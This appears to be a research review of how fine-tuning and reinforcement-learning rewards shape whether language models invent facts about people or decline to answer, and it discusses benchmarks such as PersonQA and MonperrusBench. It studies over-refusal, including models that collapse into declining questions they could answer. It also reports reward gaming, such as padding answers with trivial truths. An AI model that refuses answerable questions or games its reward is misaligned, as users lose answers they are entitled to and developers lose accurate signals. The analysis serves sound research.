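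Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their account covers wholly unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. It therefore does little to explain cases like Claude's invented answer about Andrej Karpathy, where the model had learned the name but not the fact.

### How true answers can teach invention

The same account implies that ordinary fine-tuning can do harm even when every training answer is true. If the model can't recall where Willenborg was born, training it to answer "Miami" rewards it for naming a plausible city without knowing the right one. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues measured this harm in Google's PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They collected 170 answers per question and counted a fact as unknown only if none was correct.

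One version of the model trained only on unknown facts. When they stopped its training early, it still answered 95.6% of test questions about well-known facts correctly. When they continued until it had memorised the whole training set, the figure fell to 55.8%. A version trained for equally long on well-known facts scored 98.4%. The model was slow to learn the unknown facts, so most of the harm came late. Across mixed training sets, this formula predicted test accuracy well:

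$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u .$$

Here *k* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and *u* is the corresponding share for unknown facts. The harm also spread to other types of question. For instance, learning unknown facts about where things are located could make the model worse at answering questions about who founded a company.

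Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, studied the mechanism using 3,000 invented people, which let them control exactly what a small model knew. They first taught it the birth year, death year, degree subject and university of 2,000 of them. When they then trained it on one attribute, such as university, using only the other 1,000 people, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it already knew. The model also gave less weight to the person's name when producing the answer, as would be expected if it were learning to guess regardless of the question. Limiting this change during training reduced the loss of accuracy. So did ending the training with facts the model already knew. When these made up 20% of the training data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on known facts.

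Relabelling prevents much of this harm. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set of half known and half unknown questions and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". When the model was trained on the true answers instead, its accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% as training continued. After relabelling, it was right on 61.8% of the questions it answered, however long it trained. R-Tuning's main version may be riskier because it still trains the model to give true answers it doesn't know, and only adds "I am unsure" after them.

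A developer shouldn't relabel everything the model finds difficult as "I don't know". Training only on the best-known facts gave an overall accuracy of 40.5%, while training on facts that the model's most probable answer got right only some of the time gave 43.6%. A high threshold for counting a fact as known would relabel many of these useful examples as "I don't know".

### Why the model declines too much

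The table below gives results for all test questions, including those the models declined to answer. The first two pairs of rows come from Zhang and colleagues, the third pair from Gekhman and colleagues, and the last three rows from Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*.

| Model and test | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
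| LLaMA 13B, fact types seen in training | True answers | 66.5% | 33.5% | 0% |
| | Relabelled | 38.3% | 5.7% | 56.0% |
| LLaMA 13B, new fact types | True answers | 41.8% | 58.2% | 0% |
| | Relabelled | 23.0% | 7.2% | 69.8% |
| PaLM 2-S | True answers | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| | Relabelled | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | None | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| | Relabelled | 45.4% | 13.2% | 41.4% |
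| | Relabelled, with Zhu's remedy | 43.5% | 10.9% | 45.6% |

Relabelling reduced wrong answers by more than half in every case, but the models also gave fewer correct ones. Llama 3 lost about a third of its correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this over-refusal to two conflicts in the training data. The first arises when similar questions get opposite labels. In their example, a model correctly places O'Hare airport in Chicago but wrongly gives Chicago as the location of an airport in Rockford. The training data keeps the answer to the first question and replaces the answer to the second with "I don't know", although the model's activations for the two questions are almost the same. After training, the model declines the O'Hare question too. Questions about two footballers from the same club could cause the same problem if the model knew only one of them.

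The second conflict arises because the labels are fixed before training, but the model's ability to answer changes during it. The researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 on the facts it already knew best and tested it again on multiple-choice questions. The probability it gave the right answer rose for 69% of the questions where that probability had started below one half. A developer who labelled these questions before training would teach the model to decline some that it was becoming able to answer.

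Their remedy, CRaFT, uses that brief fine-tuning as a rehearsal and discards any unknown question on which the model does not get worse during it. Of the rest, it keeps the known questions with the most consistent answers and the unknown ones with the least consistent, which removes many of the near-identical pairs. A possible drawback is that questions to which the model always gives the same false answer will tend to be left out of the training set, so the model may never learn to withhold that answer.

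CRaFT improved the authors' combined score in all eight comparisons with plain relabelling, covering two models and four tests. The score is

$$\text{THS} = C - W\,\frac{C_0}{W_0},$$

where *C* and *W* are the shares of correct and wrong answers after training, and *C*<sub>0</sub> and *W*<sub>0</sub> are the shares before it. Llama 3 originally gave about two correct trivia answers for every wrong one, so each wrong answer costs about two points, and CRaFT raises the score from 18.8 to 21.5. If a wrong answer cost only one point, plain relabelling would score 32.2 and CRaFT 32.6, which is nearly a tie.

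In seven of the eight comparisons, the models gave a smaller share of correct answers and declined more often. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that CRaFT reduces over-refusal. Its clearer benefit is fewer wrong answers. Conflicting labels may still cause over-refusal, but these results don't show that removing the conflicts restores the lost answers.

### From one set of people to another

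Training a model to say it does not know someone is useful only if the behavior extends to people outside the training set. The biography experiments included tests on 5,000 new people, but these people came from the same collection as the training examples, and the prompts had the same wording. None of these studies trained a model on one kind of person, such as athletes, and tested it on another, such as academics.

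The closest evidence comes from a test on new kinds of question, where a model's caution carried over better than its ability to tell which questions to decline. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA 13B on types of fact it had not been trained on, wrong answers stayed rare, at 7%, but correct answers fell to 23%, compared with 34% for the original model before any fine-tuning.

Yang and colleagues asked their trivia-trained models who wrote each of 1,000 scientific papers published in 2023, after the models' knowledge ended. The original model never declined. The version with a simple threshold declined 34% of the time, and the versions that used confidence or all ten samples declined 80–87%. This is encouraging, but a model that refused every question about who wrote a paper would have scored 100%. The models declined 4–9% of 1,000 easy comparison questions, which covered general topics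 such as films, food and sport, so we can't tell from these results whether the models would still say who wrote a paper they knew.

Transfer was much weaker when the format changed. On multiple-choice tests, the version that expressed confidence in words declined fewer than 3% of the questions it couldn't answer. Adding 284 multiple-choice examples to the training data raised this to 15%. The same examples raised the rate from 10% to 79% for the version trained on all ten samples, but that version then declined 45% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

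Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, also report that supervised honesty training often generalised poorly in their experiments. Wording may be part of the reason. Dang and colleagues found that the damage from unknown facts spread mainly to questions that shared words with the training examples, even when their meanings differed. If abstention spreads the same way, a model trained on "Where was X born?" might decline that question about someone it doesn't know but still invent an answer to "Tell me about X's childhood".

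## How do reinforcement learning rewards balance wrong answers against refusals?

Relabelled examples set the right reply to each question before training starts, although the model's ability to answer changes as it learns. Reinforcement learning instead scores the answers the model produces during training, so what the model learns depends on how a wrong answer scores compared with "I don't know".

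The usual choice is a three-way reward: +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −*k* for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds *k*/(1 + *k*), which is 50% for *k* = 1 and 75% for *k* = 3. A model with a 60% chance of naming a politician's birthplace correctly should therefore answer if *k* = 1 and abstain if *k* = 3. An open rubric with penalty *k* uses the same scores, but here training has to build the behaviour into the weights, and it doesn't always succeed.

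### How training compares answers

Most of this research uses group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers, often eight. GRPO then gives each answer *i* an advantage, based on its reward *r<sub>i</sub>* and the rewards of the whole group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)} .$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

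Suppose seven of the eight answers to a question about someone are wrong and the eighth is "I don't know". With *k* = 1, the mean reward is −0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The abstention gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65, and each wrong answer gets −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. The table shows this group and some others.

| Group of eight answers | Each correct answer | Each abstention | Each wrong answer |
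|---|---|---|---|
| 7 wrong, 1 abstention | – | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 correct, 6 wrong, 1 abstention | +2.33 | +0.90 | −0.54 |
| 5 correct, 2 wrong, 1 abstention | +0.73 | −0.44 | −1.60 |
| 1 correct, 7 abstentions | +2.65 | −0.38 | – |
| 1 wrong, 7 abstentions | – | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 abstentions | – | 0 | – |

Training therefore strongly reinforces abstention when every attempt to answer fails. This is appropriate if the model doesn't know the fact, but eight samples can't establish that. A model that recalls a fact in 10% of attempts will get seven in a row wrong 48% of the time. More training might have made the correct answer common, but these samples contain no correct answer to reinforce. Once the model abstains in all eight samples, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from the question.

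The size of the penalty can also cancel out. With *k* = 3, the mean and standard deviation in the first row both triple, so the advantages stay the same. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model answers so rarely that a group contains at most one answer, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and a lone wrong one gets −2.65, whatever the value of *k*. Training then favours answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose a penalty of 3 to set that threshold at 75%.

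### A first success

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with the three-way reward and *k* = 1. The training questions came from CRAG, a set of factual questions on subjects such as sport, film and finance, including some about people. The table gives Llama's closed-book results on CRAG. The two-way reward treats an abstention as a wrong answer, so it is equivalent to accuracy scoring.

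| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| Relabelled examples | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% |
| Two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

Averaged over CRAG and three other question sets, the three-way reward cut Llama's wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%, while its correct answers fell only from 32.1% to 31.0%. Qwen's correct answers fell more, from 22.7% to 18.6%. The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from a version of Llama that received retrieved documents with each question. That version's correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The relabelling marked a question as unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong, so a higher threshold for counting a question as known might have done better.

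The three-way reward also led to less abstention on unrelated tasks than relabelling did. On school mathematics problems, the model trained on relabelled examples declined to answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the model trained with the three-way reward.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers graded answers during training. When they replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule-based check, the trained model declined about 96% of questions and got none right. A likely reason is that such checks reject correct answers in unexpected wording. Questions about people are prone to this problem because a person can have a maiden name, a stage name and several spellings. If the grader rejects most correct answers, nearly every attempt is marked wrong, so training favors abstaining.

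### When the model stops answering

Collapse can happen even with a capable grader. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same two models closed-book on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches that includes many about people. With the three-way reward and batches of 64 questions, the model soon declined every question and stopped learning. Larger batches avoided total collapse, but accuracy still dropped early in training. Most of the groups that affected how often the model abstained contained only wrong answers and abstentions, as in the first row of the advantage table.

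Their remedy, also called KARL, makes the reward depend on the group. If at least one of the eight answers is correct, correct answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn -1. If none is correct, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn -1. Used alone, this rule still encourages abstention too early, so training has two stages. In the first stage, half of the questions use a reward of +1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, a group with only wrong answers and abstentions has no effect, which gives the model time to get better at answering. In the second stage, every question uses the group-dependent reward.

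| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| | Two-way reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| | Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| | Two-way reward | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| | Three-way reward | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

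The three-way reward can make a model answer far fewer questions correctly. On Natural Questions, Llama answered 56.3% correctly when training rewarded only accuracy, but 34.9% with the three-way reward. Lucky guesses must account for some of the difference, but 21 points is a lot. KARL recovered about a third of the difference.

Whether KARL is better overall depends on how much a wrong answer counts against a model. For Llama, KARL gave 7.8 points more correct answers than the three-way reward and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it comes out ahead only if a wrong answer counts less than 1.5 times as much as a correct one. For Qwen, the limit is about 0.75, so the plain three-way reward is better even at *k* = 1. Gao and colleagues rank KARL first for both models because their score penalises frequent abstention more heavily. The group-dependent reward also drops the threshold. If a model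 gets a person's birthplace right in one of eight tries, abstaining is penalised as much as naming the wrong city.

Two further experiments show that training can make a model abstain too rarely as well as too often. When the first stage used only the two-way reward, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce. When the model was trained on questions it already got right about 90% of the time, it declined only 0.5% of test questions and got 51% wrong. Training only on questions about celebrities would probably fail in the same way.

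*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller correction by adding 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of each abstention, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers in the group that were correct. This discourages abstention on questions that the model mostly gets right. On a broad test of abstention, *TIAR* beat the three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets with almost no change in accuracy. But in a group with seven wrong answers and one abstention, *p̂* is 0 and the correction raises the abstention's advantage from 2.65 to 3.65, so it doesn't address the collapse that Gao and colleagues describe.

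### Paying more or less for "I don't know"

A developer can also change the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention scores *a*, answering has the higher expected reward when 2*p* − 1 > *a*, or *p* > (1 + *a*)/2, where *p* is the probability that the answer is correct. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied *a* for two small models, Granite 3.3 2B and Qwen3 4B, in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*. They used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, and none of the questions were about specific people.

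| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: correct / wrong / declined | Qwen: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Each question has four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. At an abstention reward of −0.5, guessing and abstaining have the same expected reward, and neither model abstained. At higher rewards, Granite went from declining 7% of questions to declining 78% in a single step, while Qwen changed gradually. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump is far too large to be chance. Because the two models responded so differently to the same rewards, a developer can't rely on a calculated threshold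 to predict when a model will abstain.

The same training produced no abstention on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite had declined only 0.03% of these problems before training, so there was almost nothing to reinforce. It did abstain when it first had supervised training in which "I don't know" replaced either a random 30% of the answers or the answers to questions it had got wrong. The models that never declined a question about a real or invented person in Brzezinka's tests might also need supervised training first.

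Wei and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CRAG with retrieved documents. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% and correct answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. They recommend 0 because it gives the highest score when wrong answers are subtracted from correct ones. If each wrong answer subtracted three points instead of one, 0.5 would score higher.

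### Why a collapsed model stays silent

Two things might be expected to stop a collapse. Questions that the model can answer still reward it for answering, and reinforcement learning usually includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its original behaviour. Che and colleagues prove that both can fail. They describe a model's tendency to answer by a number *v*, which gives a probability of answering σ(*v*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*v*</sup>). If the model would answer a question correctly with probability *q*, training pushes *v* up or down in proportion to

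$$\sigma(v)\,\bigl(1-\sigma(v)\bigr)\,\bigl[(1+k)\,q - k - \beta\,(v - v_0)\bigr] .$$

Inside the square brackets, (1 + *k*)*q* − *k* is the average gain from answering (*q* for right answers minus *k*(1 − *q*) for wrong ones), and β(*v* − *v*<sub>0</sub>) is the KL penalty's pull towards the original value *v*<sub>0</sub>. The factor in front of the brackets multiplies both terms. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one question in a thousand. So when the model almost stops answering, the reward for answering and the pull back to its old behaviour both become about 250 times weaker.

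The model uses some of the same internal signals for different questions, so learning to decline hard ones also lowers *v* for easy ones. A model that could set *v* separately for each question would end up close to the right threshold. Collapse also requires that answering every question would lose points on average.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 1.5B with a penalty of 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%. The questions came from TriviaQA and PopQA, two sets of factual questions, many about people. Of the training questions, 80% were hard (the model got them right only 15–35% of the time) and 20% were easy (it got them right at least 90% of the time). On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps in all three runs. The model could still answer them correctly 94–97% of the time when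 forced to respond. As a control, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones.

The 1.5B model had not recovered after 8,000 steps. A single run with the 7B version collapsed just as fast, declined to answer for about 6,000 steps and then began answering again. Its median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so it still declined many questions it could answer. These runs didn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so a collapse can happen without that part of GRPO. A developer could easily miss the problem, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops giving wrong answers.

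The researchers chose this mixture to meet the conditions for collapse, and they made the model choose with its first word whether to answer or refuse. Ordinary training is less extreme. With documents, the untrained Llama in Wei and colleagues' study was right more often than wrong, so answering everything gained points at *k* = 1. On Natural Questions without documents, the same model got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong, and Gao and colleagues found heavy abstention in that setting. A training set mostly of obscure people would be closer to the second case.

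Che and colleagues propose taking abstention out of training. The model answers every question and produces a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. Each answer earns 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a right answer earns 2 more points. The formula gives the highest average score when *c* equals the true chance of being right. Without the 2 extra points, a model could score well by answering badly and reporting a confidence of zero. After training, the developer withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold, which can be changed without retraining. The share of easy questions that the 1.5B model would answer with a threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and the 7B model reached 98%. However, the researchers read the confidence from the model's activations, so the results don't show that a model can learn to state it reliably in words.

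### Checking whole answers against documents

The rewards above need a reference answer, which a request such as "Tell me about this person" doesn't have. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, instead check responses against web pages, a method they call Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. They collected real requests that people had sent to chatbots and stored up to ten relevant web pages for each. During training, a search program selects passages from those pages, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, compares them with the whole response. The response gets a reward of 1 if the second model finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The model being trained has no access to the pages, and after training it answers without retrieving documents.

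This all-or-nothing reward strongly discourages long answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, a response with 30 independent claims has a 21% chance of earning the reward, and one with 13 claims has a 51% chance. Leaving out a doubtful claim therefore helps more than adding a safe one. If the reward is instead based on the share of correct claims, a model can raise it by adding trivial or irrelevant truths. Training Qwen3 8B with such a reward lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, from 54.7 to 42.2, while training it with the all-or-nothing reward lowered the score only to 53.9.

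"I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns 1, the same as a correct answer. The reward alone therefore favours abstaining unless the model is certain to be right, and other parts of the training have to preserve correct answers. In a group that contains only correct answers and abstentions, every advantage is zero, so the reward changes the model only when a group includes a wrong answer. The KL penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. When the researchers set it too low, the model wrote short, uninformative responses. They also stopped training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%. Che and colleagues' analysis suggests that the KL penalty offers little protection once abstention becomes common, so stopping early may be important.

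PopQA is a set of short questions about subjects of varying fame, including people's occupations and birthplaces. After training, Qwen3 8B declined 55.2% of them. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, and accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that correct answers fell from about 20.4% of all questions to 18.0%. When told to always give its best guess, the trained model got 20.6% right, slightly more than before training. So training had not reduced the number of questions it could answer correctly, but it was declining roughly one in eight of them. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the trained model declined 27.5% of questions, and wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%.

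Only one test in these studies, Biography, consists entirely of questions about people. CRAG, Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA mix people with other subjects, so results for people could differ from their overall scores. The science, medicine and mathematics tests show only whether abstention carries over to other fields.

In the Biography task, a model writes about a named person, and a grader checks each claim against retrieved text. The share of claims without support fell from 76.2% to 45.8% for Qwen3 8B and from 81.9% to 46.5% for the 4B version. The 8B model's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of supported claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Unsupported claims therefore fell by about three-quarters, from about 21 per biography to 5, which is a much better trade-off than on PopQA. By these averages, more than a third of the remaining claims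 still had no support. The published rate of 45.8% is somewhat higher, presumably because it weights every biography equally.

The reward penalises only contradictions, so a claim that the stored pages neither support nor contradict still earns the full reward. For a little-known person such as a town councillor, an invented birthday would pass if none of the pages gave the real one. Chen and colleagues also discarded any request for which they found fewer than three pages, because so little evidence rarely allows a reliable check. This filter is sensible for grading, but it excludes from training many of the people a model is most likely to invent facts about.

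## How often do models fabricate or decline when they cannot search?

The training experiments mostly used small open models. For commercial chatbots, much of the evidence comes from system cards, the reports on safety and abilities that developers publish when they release a model. Few of their tests are about people. The best-known exception is PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people with answers taken from publicly available facts.

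### PersonQA

OpenAI's (2025) system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini lists PersonQA "hallucination rates" of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to small models having less world knowledge, so the models were evidently answering without looking anything up.

Accuracy and hallucination rate are most likely both shares of all questions, with the remainder made up of abstentions and perhaps a few replies that were neither right nor wrong. The last three columns of this table are based on that interpretation. OpenAI describes the test as measuring accuracy "on attempted answers", which would exclude abstentions, but then the two rates would add up to 100%, and o1's add up to 63%. The card also has results for SimpleQA, which is not limited to people.

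| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% | 83% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% | 100% |
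| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% | 99% |

From o1 to o3, abstentions on PersonQA fell by 29 percentage points, correct answers rose by 12 and wrong answers rose by 17. Fewer abstentions could account for the whole rise in wrong answers. If o3 did exactly as well as o1 on the questions o1 answered, then it got 12 of every 29 additional questions right, or 41%, compared with o1's 75% on the questions it answered. This lower rate is plausible if o1 had been declining the questions it was least likely to get right. OpenAI similarly explains that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones.

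The totals can't prove this, because o3 may also have got some questions wrong that o1 got right. If the extra questions o3 answered were no harder than the others, o1's error rate of 25% would have given o3 wrong answers on about 23% of all questions. Fewer abstentions would explain only 7 of the 17 points, and the other 10 would come from o3 being less reliable in general. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

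The smaller model, o4-mini, answered a larger share of questions incorrectly than o1, by 32 percentage points. The share it declined was 21 points lower and the share it answered correctly was 11 points lower, so about two-thirds of the increase in wrong answers corresponds to fewer abstentions and one-third to less knowledge.

Per hundred questions, o3 gave 12 more correct answers than o1 but also 17 more wrong ones, so it is better than o1 only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. Ranked by accuracy alone, o3 comes first. With one point added for each correct answer and one subtracted for each wrong answer, o1 scores 31, o3 scores 26 and o4-mini scores −12.

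The SimpleQA rows show that a model's rate of wrong answers can depend greatly on the subject of the questions. o1 answered 47% of questions correctly on both SimpleQA and PersonQA, but it answered 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly and only 16% of the PersonQA questions, which are about people. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Training may have made o1 more cautious about people, as seems to have happened with Gemma, or PersonQA may contain more names that o1 did not recognise at all. From o1 to o3, wrong answers rose by 7 points on SimpleQA and by much more on PersonQA, so the SimpleQA scores alone would not have revealed the larger rise in questions about people.

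PersonQA scores are hard to interpret further because OpenAI has published so little about the test. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) noted that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared only the scores, and he doubted that the increase from 16% to 33% deserved dozens of headlines. Nobody can calculate a margin of error without the number of questions. Readers also don't know how famous the people in the test are, so they can't use the 33% to estimate how likely o3 is to invent something about a particular person. The rate is presumably much lower for a head of state and could be much higher for a town councillor.

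Aigazine reports that the system card for GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, gives error rates on thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. In its reasoning mode, GPT-5.2 made incorrect claims about 0.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.1, and 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These rates cover everything people ask ChatGPT about, including many easy questions, so they can't be directly compared with the earlier 33% rate on PersonQA.

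### One man's biography

People can check a model's claims about their own lives without an outside source. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) did this by sending models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counting the false statements in each reply. He is a software engineering researcher who isn't widely known and has no known namesakes. He used the developers' APIs instead of the chat websites and turned randomness off where possible. His ranking lists 33 models, queried between April 2025 and February 2026.

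| False statements | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 1–2 | 6 | GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 4–5 | 7 | Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3.1 |
| 7–8 | 5 | GPT-4, o4-mini, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 |
| 9 or more | 2 | Grok 4, gpt-oss-20b |

Most of the errors would look plausible to a stranger. Monperrus received his doctorate from the University of Rennes 1 in 2008, but models gave the year as 2007 or 2009, or the place as Lille or Bordeaux. He did his postdoctoral work in Darmstadt, but models placed it in Montreal, Gothenburg, Rennes and Lille. Five models each invented a different name for his research group, all including the word "software". Two models gave his birth year as 1978 instead of 1981, and Grok 4 added an interest in photography.

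Some errors gave him credit for other people's work. Two models named him as an author of GenProg, a program-repair tool, and DeepSeek V3.1 credited him with a tool built entirely by his former students. Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy was similar. Three models, from xAI and OpenAI, wrongly credited him with winning a European Research Council grant, so a user who compared two chatbots' answers could have found that they seemed to confirm the false award.

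The thirteen error-free replies are weaker evidence that developers can eliminate hallucination than Monperrus takes them to be, because he counted only errors, and a reply of "I don't know" would also have scored zero. The shortest reply, from GPT-5-nano, had no errors, while the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was eight times as long and had at least ten. Six of the thirteen models are also on his list of models that used first-person phrases such as "I don't have", so some of them may have said little or partly declined. Such phrases don't guarantee accuracy, since Grok 4 is also on the list. To tell a knowledgeable model from a cautious one, he would also have to report how many true facts each reply contained.

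The results also don't support a detailed ranking. Each model gave only one reply to one prompt, and GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made zero, two and zero errors, which could easily be chance. Monperrus's table gives little support for his suggestion that smaller models invent details more often. GPT-4o-mini made no errors and the larger GPT-4o made two, while the tiny Gemma 3 1B made two and Gemini 3 Pro made four.

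The choice of subject also limits what the test shows. Monperrus is an academic with many publications and widely used software, so models have much more to learn from about him than about the average individuals he describes himself as representing. In NameRank, models recognised computer science faculty far more often than many other groups of real people. His paper also prints the correct answers next to the false ones, so future models may do better on this test because they have trained on the paper.

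Checking more people this way would take many volunteers, so Monperrus tried to automate part of it. He gave five models a list of all the errors he had found and asked them which ones appeared in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5% of the errors present, and nearly 99% of those it flagged were actually there. GPT-4o-mini found 34%, and most of those it flagged were not there. These graders can only match known errors, so the subject still has to read each new model's biography to catch new ones.

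### "No widely recognized figure"

Another model, Qwen3-235B, replied that there was no widely recognised figure named Martin Monperrus. Monperrus accepts that this is true, but considers the lack of any biography "a different kind of failure".

Declining was over-refusal if Qwen3-235B could have correctly described him as a software engineering researcher. A single reply doesn't settle this, but asking the same model ten times for his field and employer would help. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model in the same family, did write a biography, but it contained seven errors, including the wrong university for his doctorate. That suggests a full biography from the larger model might have been unreliable too, although the larger model could still have stated his profession correctly.

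The wording "No widely recognized figure" is a separate problem because it turns a gap in the model's memory into a claim about the person. A model may have some evidence about whether it recognises a name, but much less about whether other people do. The claim happened to be acceptable here, but it would be false about somebody who became famous after the model's training ended, and a user checking a job applicant might conclude that the applicant had exaggerated. "I don't know who that is" would have been just as cautious without judging his reputation.

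### What the newest models do on general questions

The most recent closed-book results come from tests that are not specifically about people. The main one is *AA-Omniscience*, whose index is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. A model that declined every question would therefore score zero. In November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero.

Anthropic used the benchmark's public questions, which cover 41 topics, to test Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, but looser safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for the two models reports a net score of 0.57 for Mythos 5.1. It declined only about 2% of the questions, so it answered roughly 77% correctly and 21% wrongly. The table compares Mythos 5.1 with the two models that tied for the highest accuracy in November 2025. Most of the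 figures are calculated from the published accuracies, hallucination rates and net scores.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate, *W*/(*W* + *A*) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 64% | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 77% | 21% | 2% | about 90% | 57 |

Mythos 5.1 gave less than half as many wrong answers as GPT-5, but its hallucination rate was higher. There were few questions it did not get right, but it almost always gave a wrong answer to those instead of declining. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) reports the same pattern for the earlier Claude Fable 5, which ranked first on both accuracy and the overall index but fifteenth on how often it declined instead of answering incorrectly. A model can rank high on the index despite this weakness because correct answers offset wrong guesses.

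Newer models have not consistently declined more often. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If the two scores are about equal, the extra correct and incorrect answers roughly cancel out, so about half of the extra attempts were correct. That leaves the score about the same with a penalty of 1 point per error, but a penalty of 3 would lower it by about 100 points for every hundred extra attempts. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Fable 5.

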